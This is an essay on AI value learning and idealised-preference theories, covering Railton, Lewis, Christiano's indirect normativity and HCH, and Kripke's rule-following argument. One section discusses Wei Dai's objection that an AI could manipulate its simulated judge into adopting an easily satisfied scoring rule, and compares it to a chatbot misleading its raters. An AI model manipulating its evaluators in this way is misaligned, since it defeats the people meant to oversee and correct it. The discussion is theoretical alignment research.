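Role norms don't remove the gap between given and correct answers. To help someone well, an assistant has to know what that person is trying to achieve, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that judging helpfulness partly involves estimating another person's goals. They would also allow ordinary reward learning for narrow tasks such as travel planning, where people can usually say how they weigh one thing against another. An assistant that follows the norms of its role perfectly can still send a traveller to Bali if nobody knows there is a problem with the passport.

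Given answers can also differ from correct ones when the questions are about norms. Developers would have to find out what a good assistant does, presumably by asking people. The harm ratings in PluriHarms were answers to roughly this kind of question, and some of them changed greatly with the wording. If the negotiated agreement is what makes something a norm, then people's answers create the norm as votes create a mandate, and like votes, they can be misinformed. For example, doctors and patients' groups might agree that a medical chatbot should never mention survival odds because they wrongly believe that patients don't want to hear them.

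The proposal is still worthwhile because it moves part of the problem to a setting where people have a better chance of answering well. The people negotiating a norm can take months, hear evidence and publish their reasons, while raters may have seconds for each answer. Critics can also challenge a published norm in ways they can't challenge a score inside a reward model.

### Sorting questions by what their answers do

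Two checks sort most preference questions. First, could the person learn a fact about the options that would make her withdraw her answer as mistaken? If so, her answer reports something. Regret alone doesn't count, because Joe's regrets depend on whether he is hungry. Second, would anything be missing if the learner acted on a perfect forecast of her informed answer instead of asking her? If so, her answer creates something, such as a preference or a permission.

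| Question | Could a fact show her answer to be mistaken? | Would a perfect forecast leave something missing? | What the answer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which tariff is best for the same electricity? | Yes | No | Reports |
| Cake or fruit, for someone who knows all the facts and finds that they settle nothing? | No | Yes | Creates |
| Do you agree to this operation? | Yes | Yes | Both |
| Alaska or Bali, when the assistant will book the trip? | Yes | Yes | Both |

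The learner can calculate which tariff is cheapest, assuming the customer has already told it to find her the cheapest deal. Whether someone is forecast to choose cake or fruit depends on which is at the front of the counter, so a cafeteria that acted on the forecast would be making the choice itself. A forecast that a patient would consent does not give the surgeon permission, however well informed the forecast assumes the patient to be.

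A rating of a chatbot's "Hi there!" usually fails both checks, because no fact would show that a score of 50 was wrong and nothing would be lost if the rater never gave a score. A developer can therefore leave the rating out.

The holiday question changes as the assistant helps the traveller answer it. Suppose the assistant has told her about her passport, an expedited one arrives in time, and she is torn between the beach and the glaciers. The assistant has no error left to correct, and her choice will make either trip the right one.

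## Defining the correct answer by a hypothetical one

When a person's answer reports something, there has to be something that makes the report right or wrong. A common proposal in both philosophy and AI alignment is that the correct answer is the one she would give if she were better placed to answer. In Irving and Askell's version, she has all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think. Many other versions share the same form:

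correct answer to question q for person P = the answer P would give to q in condition C

For the holiday question, C could simply be knowing when the passport will arrive, which makes Alaska the correct answer. Under this definition, the traveller can be wrong about her own preferences, because the answer she gives can differter from the one she would give under C. The correct answer still depends on what she cares about, since someone who hates the cold could learn the same fact and decide to stay at home. A learner can try to predict the hypothetical answer, although it is doubtful that anyone could ever meet more demanding versions of C.

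### What goes into the ideal conditions

Many philosophers turned to hypothetical wants because actual wants are a poor guide to what is good for a person. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and would be unhappy. Conversely, someone who would love pineapple may have no desire to taste it.

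In full-information theories, C is the condition of being fully informed. An early inspiration was John Stuart Mill's test of competent judges, which holds that if someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one, moral considerations aside, that one is better for her. In 1979 Richard Brandt counted a desire as rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Peter Railton's 1986 version adds that the person makes no errors of reasoning. The information has to be vivid because someone can know that a flight takes twenty hours without having a real sense of how the seventeenth hour feels.

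David Lewis put more weight on imagination. In 1989 he held that something is a value if people would value it under ideal conditions, which he defined as the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. He also held that to value something is to want to want it, so a smoker who craves a cigarette and wishes he didn't does not value smoking. Sobel points out that Lewis's ideal conditions require an accurate imagination but not knowledge of every fact.

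For Michael Smith, C is full rationality. A fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates well, which includes making her desires coherent. Smith, unlike Lewis, expected all fully rational people to agree about what to do in any given circumstances. If Smith is right, the "P" in the formula matters much less than it seems to, because two people in C would disagree only where their circumstances differed.

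Reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls and Nelson Goodman developed, makes C a state of agreement among a person's own views. Suppose the traveller believes that she should always take the cheapest trip, and also that she must not miss her sister's wedding in an expensive city. She can't keep both beliefs, so she revises one and keeps revising until her principles and particular judgements fit together. This removes inconsistency but doesn't by itself supply facts. Her views could be consistent and she could still leave for Bali without a passport, which is presumably why Irving and Askell add all the world's knowledge.

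Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition, described on Arbital, combines several of these ideas. It extends a person's present way of deciding in three directions. The first is more knowledge, as when the friend who asked for orange juice learns what is in the refrigerator. The second is considering more arguments, so that someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to a civilisation over time. The third is more self-understanding. A campaigner who wants to outlaw green shoes believes he is acting out of goodwill, but a printout of his emotions would show him how bitter he is towards people who wear them. This third direction also includes some increase in self-control, which Arbital says raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others.

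| Theory | Condition C | What C corrects |
|---|---|---|
| Full information (Brandt, Railton) | Vivid knowledge of the relevant facts | False and missing beliefs |
| Ideal valuing (Lewis) | Full imaginative acquaintance | A poor sense of what something would be like |
| Full rationality (Smith) | True beliefs and sound deliberation | False beliefs and incoherent desires |
| Reflective equilibrium (Rawls, Goodman) | Principles and judgements that agree | Inconsistency |
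| Extrapolated volition (Yudkowsky) | More knowledge, arguments and self-understanding | Ignorance, unexamined reasoning and self-deception |

The philosopher Toby Ord summarized Yudkowsky's view as the claim that "I should X" means that I would attempt to X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky begins *Morality as Fixed Computation* with this summary and treats it as a sign that he had failed to explain himself. He also fixes P as the person at the moment of asking, so the pill that makes the traveller love check-in desks can't make going to one the correct choice.

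### When the conditions change the question

Suppose the assistant asks the traveller whether she wants to spend twenty minutes on hold to the passport office. Under a full-information theory, the correct answer is the one she would give if she knew everything relevant. She would then know when her passport will arrive, so she would not want to call. The theory therefore makes "no" the correct answer for the actual traveller, who doesn't know when it will arrive and has an excellent reason to call.

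The philosopher Robert Shope named this mistake the conditional fallacy in 1978. It occurs when a definition places someone in a hypothetical condition that changes the thing being defined. Any ingredient of C can cause the problem. If C includes perfect self-control, for example, a person in C has no wish to leave her credit card at home before visiting a casino, even if she actually should. Smith discusses a squash player who has just lost badly and is so angry that he wants to hit his opponent with his racket. If he were fully rational, he would calmly walk over and shake hands, but in his actual state he should leave the court, because walking over would probably end in violence.

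Railton's repair is to ask the ideal person a different question. She no longer reports what she wants for herself in her ideal state, but what she would want her actual self to want or do in her actual circumstances:

correct answer to q for P = what P in condition C would want P to choose, as P actually is

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids. Philosophers call theories of this kind ideal adviser theories. They also handle the earlier cases. The calm squash player would want the angry one to leave, and the informed traveller would be glad for the uninformed one to call the passport office, since the call would lead her to book Alaska.

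The repair doesn't explain why caution is sensible. Suppose a trip costs $2,000, a strike has a 5% chance of cancelling it, and insurance against the strike costs $40. Going without insurance costs $100 on average, so a traveller who doesn't know whether there will be a strike should buy the insurance. But if there won't be one, a fully informed adviser knows that and would rather the traveller kept the $40. The adviser recommends the choice that will turn out best, which is not always the sensible choice for someone with limited knowledge.

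Even if a learner is 95% sure that the adviser would say not to buy the insurance, it should still buy it, because buying it by mistake costs $40 and declining it by mistake costs nearly $2,000. The learner therefore needs to know how much better the adviser would consider one option than another, as well as which one she would choose.

It is also unclear why all of the adviser's wants should count. An informed traveller might want her actual self to skip the holiday and give the money to famine relief. This wish may be admirable, but it doesn't show that skipping the holiday is good for her. Sobel notes that full-information theorists usually count only some of a person's informed desires towards her own good, to leave room for self-sacrifice, but have had trouble saying which ones. Conversely, an adviser who has vividly experienced every possible life may find her actual self's pleasures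 so dull that she no longer cares whether that self enjoys them.

### Scoring what the ideal judge would think

In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano puts the formula in terms an AI system could use. He defines the utility of a possible world w as

U(w) = how good he would judge w to be after idealised reflection

He then suggests replacing worlds with actions:

U′(a) = how good he would judge action a to be after idealised reflection

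The system takes whichever action has the highest expected value of U′, given its uncertainty about what he would conclude. In the insurance example, suppose the idealised judge scores each action by the money it loses. Buying the policy scores −40 whatever happens. Going without scores 0 if there is no strike and −2,000 if there is, for an expected score of −100. The system therefore buys the policy, although the judge would probably have scored going without higher.

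Christiano sees two advantages in scoring actions rather than worlds. First, actions are more familiar, whereas worlds are so large that a person might have to become very different to evaluate one. Second, the designer can postpone some philosophical questions. To calculate an action's expected utility, the designer would normally have to decide what counts as its effect and how likely each possible world is, but with U′ the idealised person can settle those questions during her reflection.

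She has to understand what each action would lead to, but she only has to be as wise as the AI system. If she would approve of an action because of consequences the system can't foresee, her approval can't guide the system anyway. Christiano calls this a lower bar than the one for a reflection process that people would trust with the entire future. He also doubts that advanced systems will work by scoring each action and picking the best, so he does not claim to have shown that the philosophy can be postponed. "Idealised reflection" is still undefined in both formulas.

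### Christiano's 2012 definition

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for this approach is indirect normativity. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines it as specifying an AI system's values indirectly, for example as what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to make it precise enough to write as a program. The definition has four steps:

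1. Developers collect brain-imaging data from a real person. The definition specifies a search through possible models for one that explains the data, and calls the result H.
2. The definition places H in T, a simulated environment with a computer of unlimited power.
3. H deliberates for as long as she likes. She can make the environment pleasant, create copies of herself or other people to work with, and simulate whole worlds.
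4. H outputs a single number. That number is the utility, and the AI system acts so as to make it as high as possible.

The system only has to reason about what this program would output. Nobody has to run it, which would take far more computing power than anyone has. Similarly, a chess player can't calculate the result of perfect play from her position, but she can be confident that giving away her queen for nothing would hurt her chances. A system as clever as its designers should be able to work out that H would give a low score to a future full of torture.

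An AI system can influence the program's output, even though the program is fixed, because H can use her computer to simulate the system and the world it acts in, then base her number on what she sees. If the system behaves well, the simulated one does too, and H gives a high score.

Christiano claims that this was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if a system pursued it without restrictions, but he doesn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. The design is attractive partly because developers don't need a theory of value in advance, since H can look for one. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical AI with questions from Stuart* prefers it to a later rival because it assumes less about what morality is.

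Precision also makes the proposal easier to attack. A commenter on *Formalizing value extrapolation*, the forum post in which Christiano announced the idea, imagined kidnapping someone and keeping him in a box for life to answer an obvious question, such as whether to cure Brad of cancer. After ten years, the captive might be mentally ill or might give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that H would have unlimited computing power and would probably use it to make herself comfortable and find company. His critic answered that someone with total control over her surroundings might put off the question forever because other simulations were more enjoyable.

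Christiano himself also pointed out that H would soon realise she was living in a hypothetical situation, which could change her views about whether people in hypothetical situations matter. This is another instance of the conditional fallacy. Under the formula, H answers a question about the real world, as Railton's repair requires, but the process of answering could still change her attitude to the question.

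An exact definition can also be useless to a learner. Another commenter in the thread suggests replacing the brain data with a cryptographic hash, a short code that is easy to compute from the data but infeasible to reverse. The definition could begin with an enormous search that recovers the data from the hash. The utility would be the same number, but a system that knew only the definition could no longer infer that H would disapprove of torture. It would have to learn about people from another source, and Christiano hoped that it would realise it could watch them or ask them questions. The hypothetical answer would then be the target, and people's given answers would be part of the evidence about it.

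*Extrapolating values without outsourcing* makes the more basic complaint that Christiano formalised a way of handing the work to simulated people, not the extrapolation itself. It proposes instead to work out the human decision procedure, idealise it by its own criteria and give the result to an AI system. The complaint is fair, since the four steps don't describe how H should get from her present values to better ones. But working out the decision procedure requires separating values from mistakes, a problem H can at least approach by examining her own thinking, with plenty of time to do it.

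### Influence on an imaginary judge

Wei Dai objected that an AI system might influence H's deliberation for its own benefit. The system can't send H a message, because she exists only in a definition. But she may simulate the system in order to judge it, and an exact simulation makes the same choices as the original. Suppose the system decides to respond to any inspection by arguing skillfully for a scoring rule that is easy to satisfy. The simulated system will then make those arguments to H. Wei Dai called this "acausal control", meaning influence without any chain of cause and effect between the system and H. On reflection, he thought this was a strong argument against indirect normativity, whatever H was supposed to output.

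A reply in the same thread is that the system has no influence if H doesn't listen to it. Researchers have long discussed putting an AI system in a "box" from which it can't affect the outside world. Here, H would instead have to keep the AI out of her own world by taking no input from it and not running it inside her simulation, just as she should not run any other dangerous program.

This is good advice, but H can't follow it forever, because the system has no reason to choose one action over another unless her score depends on what it does. Christiano accepted that H would let the system into the simulation once she was powerful enough to control it that way. Another commenter argued that the system needs to influence the final score but should not influence the people who decide what the score will measure. That distinction is right, but H has to enforce it herself, and nobody outside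 the simulation can tell her if she fails.

The danger is similar to that of a chatbot misleading the customers who rate it. Defining the target as an imaginary person's rating prevents an AI from influencing her with ordinary lies, but it could still influence her in other ways.

### A person who consults copies of herself

Christiano's later proposal, HCH (short for "Humans Consulting HCH"), replaces one person's very long deliberation with the short deliberations of many. Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH* describes a person with a machine that answers each question by perfectly imitating what she would say if she were asked it and had access to the same machine. Each time she asks it a question, she is in effect consulting a copy of herself, who can consult further copies.

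Suppose the traveller has the machine and someone asks her whether she should go to Alaska or Bali. She might ask the machine what could stop her from boarding. The copy who receives that question might ask a second copy which documents each destination requires, and a third when each document will arrive. Each copy does a small piece of work and passes back a short answer. If everyone works for an hour and asks ten questions, a process with three levels of copies below the traveller contains 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 hours of thought, although nobody thinks for more than an hour. The ideal version has no limit on the number of levels.

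HCH avoids several objections to the 2012 definition. It doesn't require anyone to spend a century in a box or build a society from scratch. Each copy is the person more or less as she is today, so her values have less time to drift. HCH also has a short definition, which requires a perfect imitation of one person answering one question, applied over and over.

Developers can also build an imperfect version of HCH by training a predictor to say what a person would answer after consulting that same predictor. A real person can answer a question with the predictor's help, and the predictor can learn from that answer. A system can't be trained this way to predict the ideal HCH, because no one can supply feedback from HCH. According to Arbital, the trained version can't be more capable than the predictor it uses, and it might not keep reflecting the person's judgement. A cautious person who refuses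 strange questions and distrusts clever answers will get less out of the process, but it is more likely to serve her interests.

Arbital calls HCH "a pretty problematic model" of enlightened judgement, though one with few competitors. One limitation is that it adds thinking but not knowledge. If the traveller remembers when she applied for her passport and how long delivery takes, a copy might combine the two facts and notice the problem. If she has never seen the delivery time, neither have her copies, and all of them could agree on Bali. HCH therefore helps most with limited reasoning, and much less with missing facts or a bias that every copy shares.

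HCH also assumes that people can break a hard question into pieces that each take an hour. That may work for planning a trip, but it is less clear that it would work for deciding whether to have a child, because a person might need months before her feelings about the question settle.

The definition might not pick out a single answer. In a comment on Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), cousin_it points out that HCH is a fixed point, meaning that it has to be consistent with its own output, and that there are probably many fixed points, some of them weird. Suppose the traveller asks the machine "Alaska or Bali?" and repeats its answer. Whichever answer the machine gives, she gives the same one, so the machine imitates her perfectly either way. Limiting the number of levels removes this ambiguity, because the copies at the bottom have no machine to ask and must answer for themselves.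 The final answer here would then be the traveller's unaided answer, Bali.

### Does the ideal answer detect the truth or make it?

The formula equates the correct answer with the hypothetical one without settling which explains the other. On one reading, Alaska is the right trip for the traveller whatever anyone would say, and her informed self says Alaska because she is well placed to recognize this. On the other, Alaska is right because her informed self would say so. Plato raised the same issue in the *Euthyphro*, where Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it.

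Most of the philosophers behind these theories intend the second reading. In Sobel's terms, the right sort of desire "grounds, not merely tracks" what is good for a person. Extrapolated volition is close to this reading, since Arbital identifies what is right for a person with the result of extrapolating her volition. G. E. Moore's open question argument is often used to challenge such identifications. It still seems to make sense to ask whether what a person would want after extrapolation is really good, which would be strange if the two were the same. Arbital replies that an identity can be true without being obvious, and that people may need long thought and many arguments to recognise this one.

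In "Why Idealize?" (2005), David Enoch argues that the second reading leaves its supporters with no good reason to idealise. Someone who wants to know the time has good reason to check that her watch's battery is charged, because the time doesn't depend on the watch and a watch in good condition tracks it more reliably. If the watch's reading determined the time, a better battery couldn't make the reading more accurate. As Enoch puts it, "whatever the reading would be, that would be the right reading". Likewise, giving the traveller more information makes sense if she is trying to detect which trip is right. But if her wants make a trip right, Enoch asks why we shouldn't use the wants she already has.

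An obvious reply is that actual wants give absurd results, such as recommending the doomed marriage, and informed wants give better ones. Enoch accepts for the sake of argument that informed wants give the right results, but says a theory needs a further rationale. He thinks philosophers start with actual wants because they want a person's good to be connected to her, then patch the theory when it gives the wrong answers. Lewis could reply that people already idealise in ordinary life, by trying to imagine an option more fully before they trust their desire for it. Enoch thinks the best explanation is that people implicitly believe there is an independent truth to track, whether or not there is one.

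Enoch concedes that his argument poses little problem for a philosopher who says the ordinary understanding of value is confused and offers idealised wants as a replacement that preserves most of what people care about. Sobel points out that Lewis, Brandt and Railton all presented their theories in much this spirit, so the argument is weaker than it looks against its best-known targets.

Sobel's main reply is that the idealisation has to get the facts about the options right. He compares it to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers clean her palate between flavours, change the order and make sure she is equally hungry each time. They don't need a view about which flavour she ought to prefer to make sure that she is responding to the pistachio rather than to the taste of her toothpaste. Similarly, a desire based on a false picture of Bali is, in a sense, not for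 Bali as it is. Someone who believes that desires make things good has a reason to prefer desires for things as they are.

He also denies that actual wants are the natural starting point. Railton's concern was that a person's good should not be alien to her, and a flavour she would love if she tried it isn't alien just because she has never heard of it. People who ask locals about restaurants don't feel that the desires they form as a result belong to someone else. Enoch was not persuaded, and in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* he again challenges theories that privilege some of people's responses over others.

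*Normative Reasons* defends idealisation with an analogy to colour. Even if an object's colour depends on how it looks to people, a theory of colour can specify the right viewing conditions. A white shirt looks red under a red lamp, but it is still white. The paper also argues that ordinary talk about reasons assumes only that people can misrepresent their reasons, and that a theory based on people's responses can allow for this as easily as one based on independent facts.

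Sobel's reply seems right about information, but the passport example gives it little support, because the traveller is mistaken only about means. Bernard Williams describes a similar case, in which a man wants to drink what is in his glass because he thinks it is gin, but it is petrol. Donald Hubin argues that a theory can handle such cases using only what people actually want for its own sake and the facts about how to get it. The traveller already wants a holiday and doesn't want to be turned away at the airport, so the theory doesn't need an imaginary traveller to give her a new want. Enoch would ask Hubin why only those wants count, but Hubin needs much less idealisation than Railton does. A theory needs the ideal person when information changes what someone wants for its own sake, as when a person who has never cared about music learns what it is like to hear it well.

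Information is also only part of C. Sobel says that an idealisation loses this rationale to the extent that it can't guarantee an accurate forecast of the options. Self-control, coherence and freedom from bias don't obviously improve the forecast. Joe in the cafeteria may know exactly what the cake and the fruit will be like. Giving him more self-control changes what he picks without correcting any of his beliefs, so a theorist needs some other reason to include self-control in C.

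Developers can put off choosing between the two readings for a while. If there are independent facts about value, H in the 2012 definition might discover them, and if there aren't, her verdict can itself determine what is valuable. The choice becomes hard to avoid once someone claims that H has answered wrongly. The critic who imagined a prisoner refusing out of spite to cure Brad assumed that this was the wrong answer. On the detecting reading, he can say that spite makes a judge unreliable. On the making reading, he needs a reason to exclude spite that doesn't already assume the right answer about Brad. Sobel's reason doesn't work, because a spiteful prisoner can have a perfectly accurate picture of Brad's cancer. The critic could instead argue that the actual person, before anyone put him in the box, would not want to be guided by spite, but this makes that person's present attitudes part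 of the definition.

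## Targets defined by answers no human could give

The prisoner in the box understands the question about Brad and could answer it on his first day. But idealising theories also define correct answers to questions that nobody could answer under the conditions those theories specify, because no one lives long enough or can hold enough in mind. How far an answer is beyond human ability depends on the condition.

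### How far out of reach

Some correct answers just happen not to be given. The traveller says Bali, but she would say Alaska if a friend phoned about her passport. An extra hour to think is a similar condition. The answer is hypothetical only because nobody has made the call or given her the hour.

Other answers would require a longer life or a better memory than any human has. Suppose the traveller has to choose between two medical treatments, and the correct answer is the one she would give if she knew all of medicine. If medicine consists of 30 million papers and she reads 20 a day, reading them all would take about 4,100 years, and she would forget nearly all of them. The condition still has a clear meaning. It describes a person who reads and remembers, as people already do, but for far longer than anyone can.

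The most distant answers could come only from a being no longer recognisably human. The definition in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* requires such an answer, because using "all the knowledge in the world" would mean weighing all of it together, which no human brain could do even if it never aged. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks theorists treat full information too casually, as if an ordinary person could have it after a few modest improvements. His best guess is that anyone who had it would be more like a god.

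| Condition | What it would take | Who could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing when the passport will arrive | A phone call | The person herself |
| An extra hour of thought | An hour | The person herself |
| All of medicine | Thousands of years and a perfect memory | A person with an impossible lifespan and memory |
| Arbitrarily long thought | No fixed limit | The person at first, and perhaps something quite different later |
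| All the knowledge in the world | A mind that can hold and weigh everything anyone knows | A being no longer recognisably human |

A theorist can reduce these demands by asking only for relevant knowledge. For the holiday question, nearly everything in the world's libraries is irrelevant, and the phone call may be enough. This works less well for a question such as what the next thousand years should be like, because almost anything could matter. Somebody also has to decide which facts are relevant, and a person who lacks a fact often can't tell whether it would have changed her mind.

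### The best move in chess

A question can have a definite answer that no human could work out. In chess, for example, every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, because the rules prevent games from going on forever. The values of earlier positions follow by working backwards from these endings. A position is won for the player whose turn it is if at least one of her moves leaves her opponent in a lost position. It is lost if every move leaves her opponent in a won position, and otherwise it is a draw. A best move is any move that preserves the position's value for her.

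Computers have solved chess positions with seven pieces or fewer by working backwards from the end of the game. Some of the wins they found take more than 500 moves, and no human player could find them at the board. Nobody has worked backwards as far as the opening position, which would mean getting through more than 10⁴⁰ positions.

Chess supports Irving and Askell's claim that a right answer can exist when no person can give it, because the rules determine the best move regardless of what any player would say. If a grandmaster thought about a position for a thousand years, her choice would be excellent evidence about the best move, but she could still be wrong. For the example to apply to preferences, something about a person has to determine the right answer, as the rules do in chess.

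Some imaginary agents have goals that determine the correct answers even to questions the agents couldn't answer themselves. Carlsmith describes a robot whose design has a slot where the programmers have written "maximize paperclips!". The better of two galaxies for this robot is the one with more paperclips, even if the robot could never count them. Its designers could also make it cleverer without changing what is in the slot. But defining the robot's goal doesn't require this idealised version, because the goal is already written in the slot.

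Carlsmith assumes that people have no such slot, only a tangle of beliefs, feelings and habits. An idealising theory therefore has to work out a person's goals from these before it can ask a cleverer version of her to pursue them. The obvious place to look is in her dispositions, meaning how she would respond to each question if asked. Philosophers have debated for decades whether dispositions can settle the answers to questions too big for anyone to consider, using a main example that is much simpler than a preference.

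### What someone means by "plus"

In a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein, the philosopher Saul Kripke imagines a sceptic who questions what people mean by "plus". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* sets out the argument. Suppose that someone has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she says 125. The sceptic tells her that the right answer is 5, because by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quus:

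x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise

Every sum she has ever done fits both plus and quus. The sceptic accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125, and that she remembers her past perfectly. He wants a fact about her that makes it true that she meant plus and not quus. He lets her cite any fact, including facts about her private thoughts.

She might reply that she was already disposed to say 125, and would have said it if asked. This rules out quus, but Kripke objects that her dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so long that she would die before hearing them in full. So the sceptic can propose another function, which gives the ordinary sum for every pair of numbers small enough that she is disposed to add them, and 5 for all other pairs. Her dispositions fit this function and addition equally well.

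Kripke argues that we cannot say she would give the right sum if she had a longer life and a bigger brain, because nobody has any idea what a person would do if her brain "had been stuffed with sufficient extra matter". She might go insane, or start to follow a rule like quus. Her defender could specify that the larger brain lets her carry out her intention to add. She would then certainly give the sum, but this assumes that she intended addition, which is what the sceptic asked the defender to show.

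Mistakes cause a separate problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* gives the example of Smith, who never carries digits and so says 19 + 19 is 28. Most people would say Smith means addition and gets it wrong. But if her dispositions determine what she means, she means a function for which 28 is the correct answer. Anyone who calls 28 a mistake must have some other way to know that she means addition.

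Kripke thought nearly all the objections come down to one: a disposition is a fact about what someone will say, while what she means by "plus" is supposed to settle what she *should* say.

### From sums to preferences

*The Rule-Following Considerations* (Boghossian, 1989) extends the argument from arithmetic to the word "horse". Nobody has a disposition to call every horse a horse, because some horses lived too long ago or too far away for anyone to encounter. Someone's dispositions therefore don't show whether she means "horse" or "nearby horse".

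Two rankings of possible futures can agree about every pair that the traveller could understand in a human lifetime and put every other pair in opposite orders. Every answer she would give, however rested and well informed she was, fits both rankings. If her preferences consist only of her dispositions, nothing makes one ranking hers rather than the other.

Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem is compatible with there being a definite fact about what she wants that the learner can't observe. Kripke's sceptic goes further and denies that there is such a fact.

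The problem of mistakes also arises for preferences. The traveller was disposed to say Bali eight times out of ten. If her dispositions fix what she wants, Bali was the right answer. A theorist who disagrees has to say which of her dispositions count, without relying on the answer he hopes to get. "What she would say if she had unlimited time to pursue what she really values" is circular in the same way as "what she would say if she could carry out her intention to add".

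But hardly anyone can believe the sceptic about "plus". People are so sure that 125 is the right answer that they conclude something must fix what "plus" means, even if philosophers can't agree what it is. It is much easier to believe that the traveller has no preference between two futures she could never understand. A reader can therefore reject Kripke's sceptic about arithmetic and still accept his conclusion about these preferences.

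### Stretching a finite disposition

Philosophers who think that dispositions do fix meaning have several replies to Kripke, and each has a counterpart for preferences.

Simon Blackburn points out that ordinary dispositions cover cases that will never arise. A fragile glass would break if someone struck it on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. A person's disposition to add might similarly extend to numbers she could never reach, because the answer is what she would get by repeating the steps she already uses. Boghossian replies that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri without changing, whereas the person might need a brain the size of the universe to add such numbers. With a brain like that she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but we would not conclude that she is disposed to beat him now.

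Jared Warren tries to account for these answers without appealing to a bigger brain. *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster* (Guardo, 2021) illustrates Warren's idea with a slow adder who is given two 15-digit numbers and will die before reaching the fourteenth column. There the adder would only have to add 1 and 3, which he is able to do. He is disposed to do each step correctly, and these dispositions together make up what Warren calls a composite disposition to give the right total.

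Christiano's HCH relies on much the same idea. But everyone who can add knows a method for breaking any sum, however long, into columns, and no one has a similar method for deciding which of two civilisations is better. If the traveller has no settled way to divide up such a question, her dispositions to answer small questions don't amount to a disposition to answer the large one.

To deal with mistakes, Warren counts only the answers that someone gives in the great majority of normal situations and would give again on checking. A situation is normal if nothing such as drink or exhaustion interferes with the person's thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a clear-headed person who reliably gives the sum could still mean some function other than addition, and so give the wrong answer every time. Ruling this out seems to require stipulating that the person means addition.

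Guardo's objection would stand even if Warren's conditions picked out all the right answers. Someone may be disposed to say 125 when sober and 5 when on LSD. Both dispositions are equally hers, so Warren must explain why only the sober one determines what she means. Guardo thinks this is an ordinary demand on a theory. Neuroscientists who claim that the neocortex stores general knowledge can cite brain scans and studies of patients with brain damage. He finds no comparable evidence for the claim that sober dispositions determine meaning.

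Anyone who defines a person's correct preferences as those they would have when calm and informed needs a similar reason for choosing that state. With addition, anyone can tell which state gives better answers by checking the sums. Joe wants cake when he is hungry in the cafeteria and regrets it when he looks in the mirror, but there is no comparable way to check which state gives the better answer about his preferences.

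David Lewis replies that addition is a simpler, more natural function than quaddition, which does one thing with small numbers and something else with large ones. The speaker's use of "plus" fits both functions, so in his view she means the more natural one. *A Critique of Kripke’s Finitude Argument* combines a similar preference for the simplest function with a lower standard for meaning addition, which someone can meet without being disposed to get sums right when they are too large to grasp. Boghossian doubts that any single idea of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions, but Lewis's reply is appealing as an account of "plus".

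Preferring simpler rankings would also rule out the one that reverses at the limit of the traveller's understanding. But simplicity is a risky guide to her other preferences, because the main reason for value learning is that human values don't seem simple. Suppose the simplest ranking that fits all her answers counts only pleasure, and she has never had to consider a future with nothing left but pleasure. Extending that ranking might give a result she would have hated, and the ranking's simplicity is no evidence that she would have been wrong to hate it.

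Kripke finds a different solution in Wittgenstein. People are entitled to say that someone means addition by "plus" when her answers agree with theirs in enough cases. Teachers and shopkeepers do judge it this way, but the test requires a community that can give the answers. When no human can answer a question, the community has no answer to compare with hers.

### Counting apples

Arbital describes a view in which "right" names a logical function, a fixed rule that takes a description of a possible state of the world and returns a verdict on it. On this view, people's brains compute the function badly, and its verdicts don't depend on what anyone would say.

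Counting is the model for this. If there are six apples on a table, there are six even if nobody looks, and even though no apple is marked "6". Six is what the function "count the apples on the table" returns for this table. A person who counts them is trying to work out what that function returns, and she can get it wrong and then correct herself.

This explains why the pill that makes secret murder seem right doesn't make it right. When someone asks her question, she has a function f in mind. After the pill, her brain computes a different function, g. Secret murder may score well under g, but the pill doesn't change what f returns for it. Similarly, if there are six apples, a drug that makes her see eight changes how she counts but not how many there are. There would still be six even if people had never learned to count.

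The function for "right" would be far more complicated. It starts with the things people already value, such as life, health and pleasure, and includes the arguments that would change their minds for good reasons. For a given person at a given moment, the result is fixed, but nobody can run the calculation, so everyone remains uncertain. Similarly, the trillion-trillionth digit of pi has a definite value even though nobody has calculated it.

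On this view, an answer that no human could give can still be informative. Arbital gives the example of asking a superintelligence how many grains of sand a person would think were on a beach if her brain could hold everything the superintelligence knew. The reply would tell her how many grains there are, even though her brain could never hold that much knowledge and has no influence on the sand. Similarly, if a trustworthy AI system told her that after long thought she would not want to eat cows, she would learn something about whether eating them is right.

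Uncertainty about the function also has limits. Suppose someone holds up a paperclip and suggests that, since people sometimes miscount, the real number of apples might be this paperclip. Even a person who is bad at arithmetic and confused about what numbers are can reject that. Arbital argues that people likewise know enough about what they mean by "right" to reject the idea that it consists of making as many paperclips as possible.

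The comparison with counting is weakest on independent checking, where it matters most. Counting has a definition that doesn't mention brains, so two people who distrust each other, or a machine, can check the same table. That is how we know that the woman who sees eight apples is the one who is mistaken. The function for "right" has no such definition, because Arbital specifies it by extrapolating somebody's brain. The only way to check that brain's answers against the function is to consult more brains.

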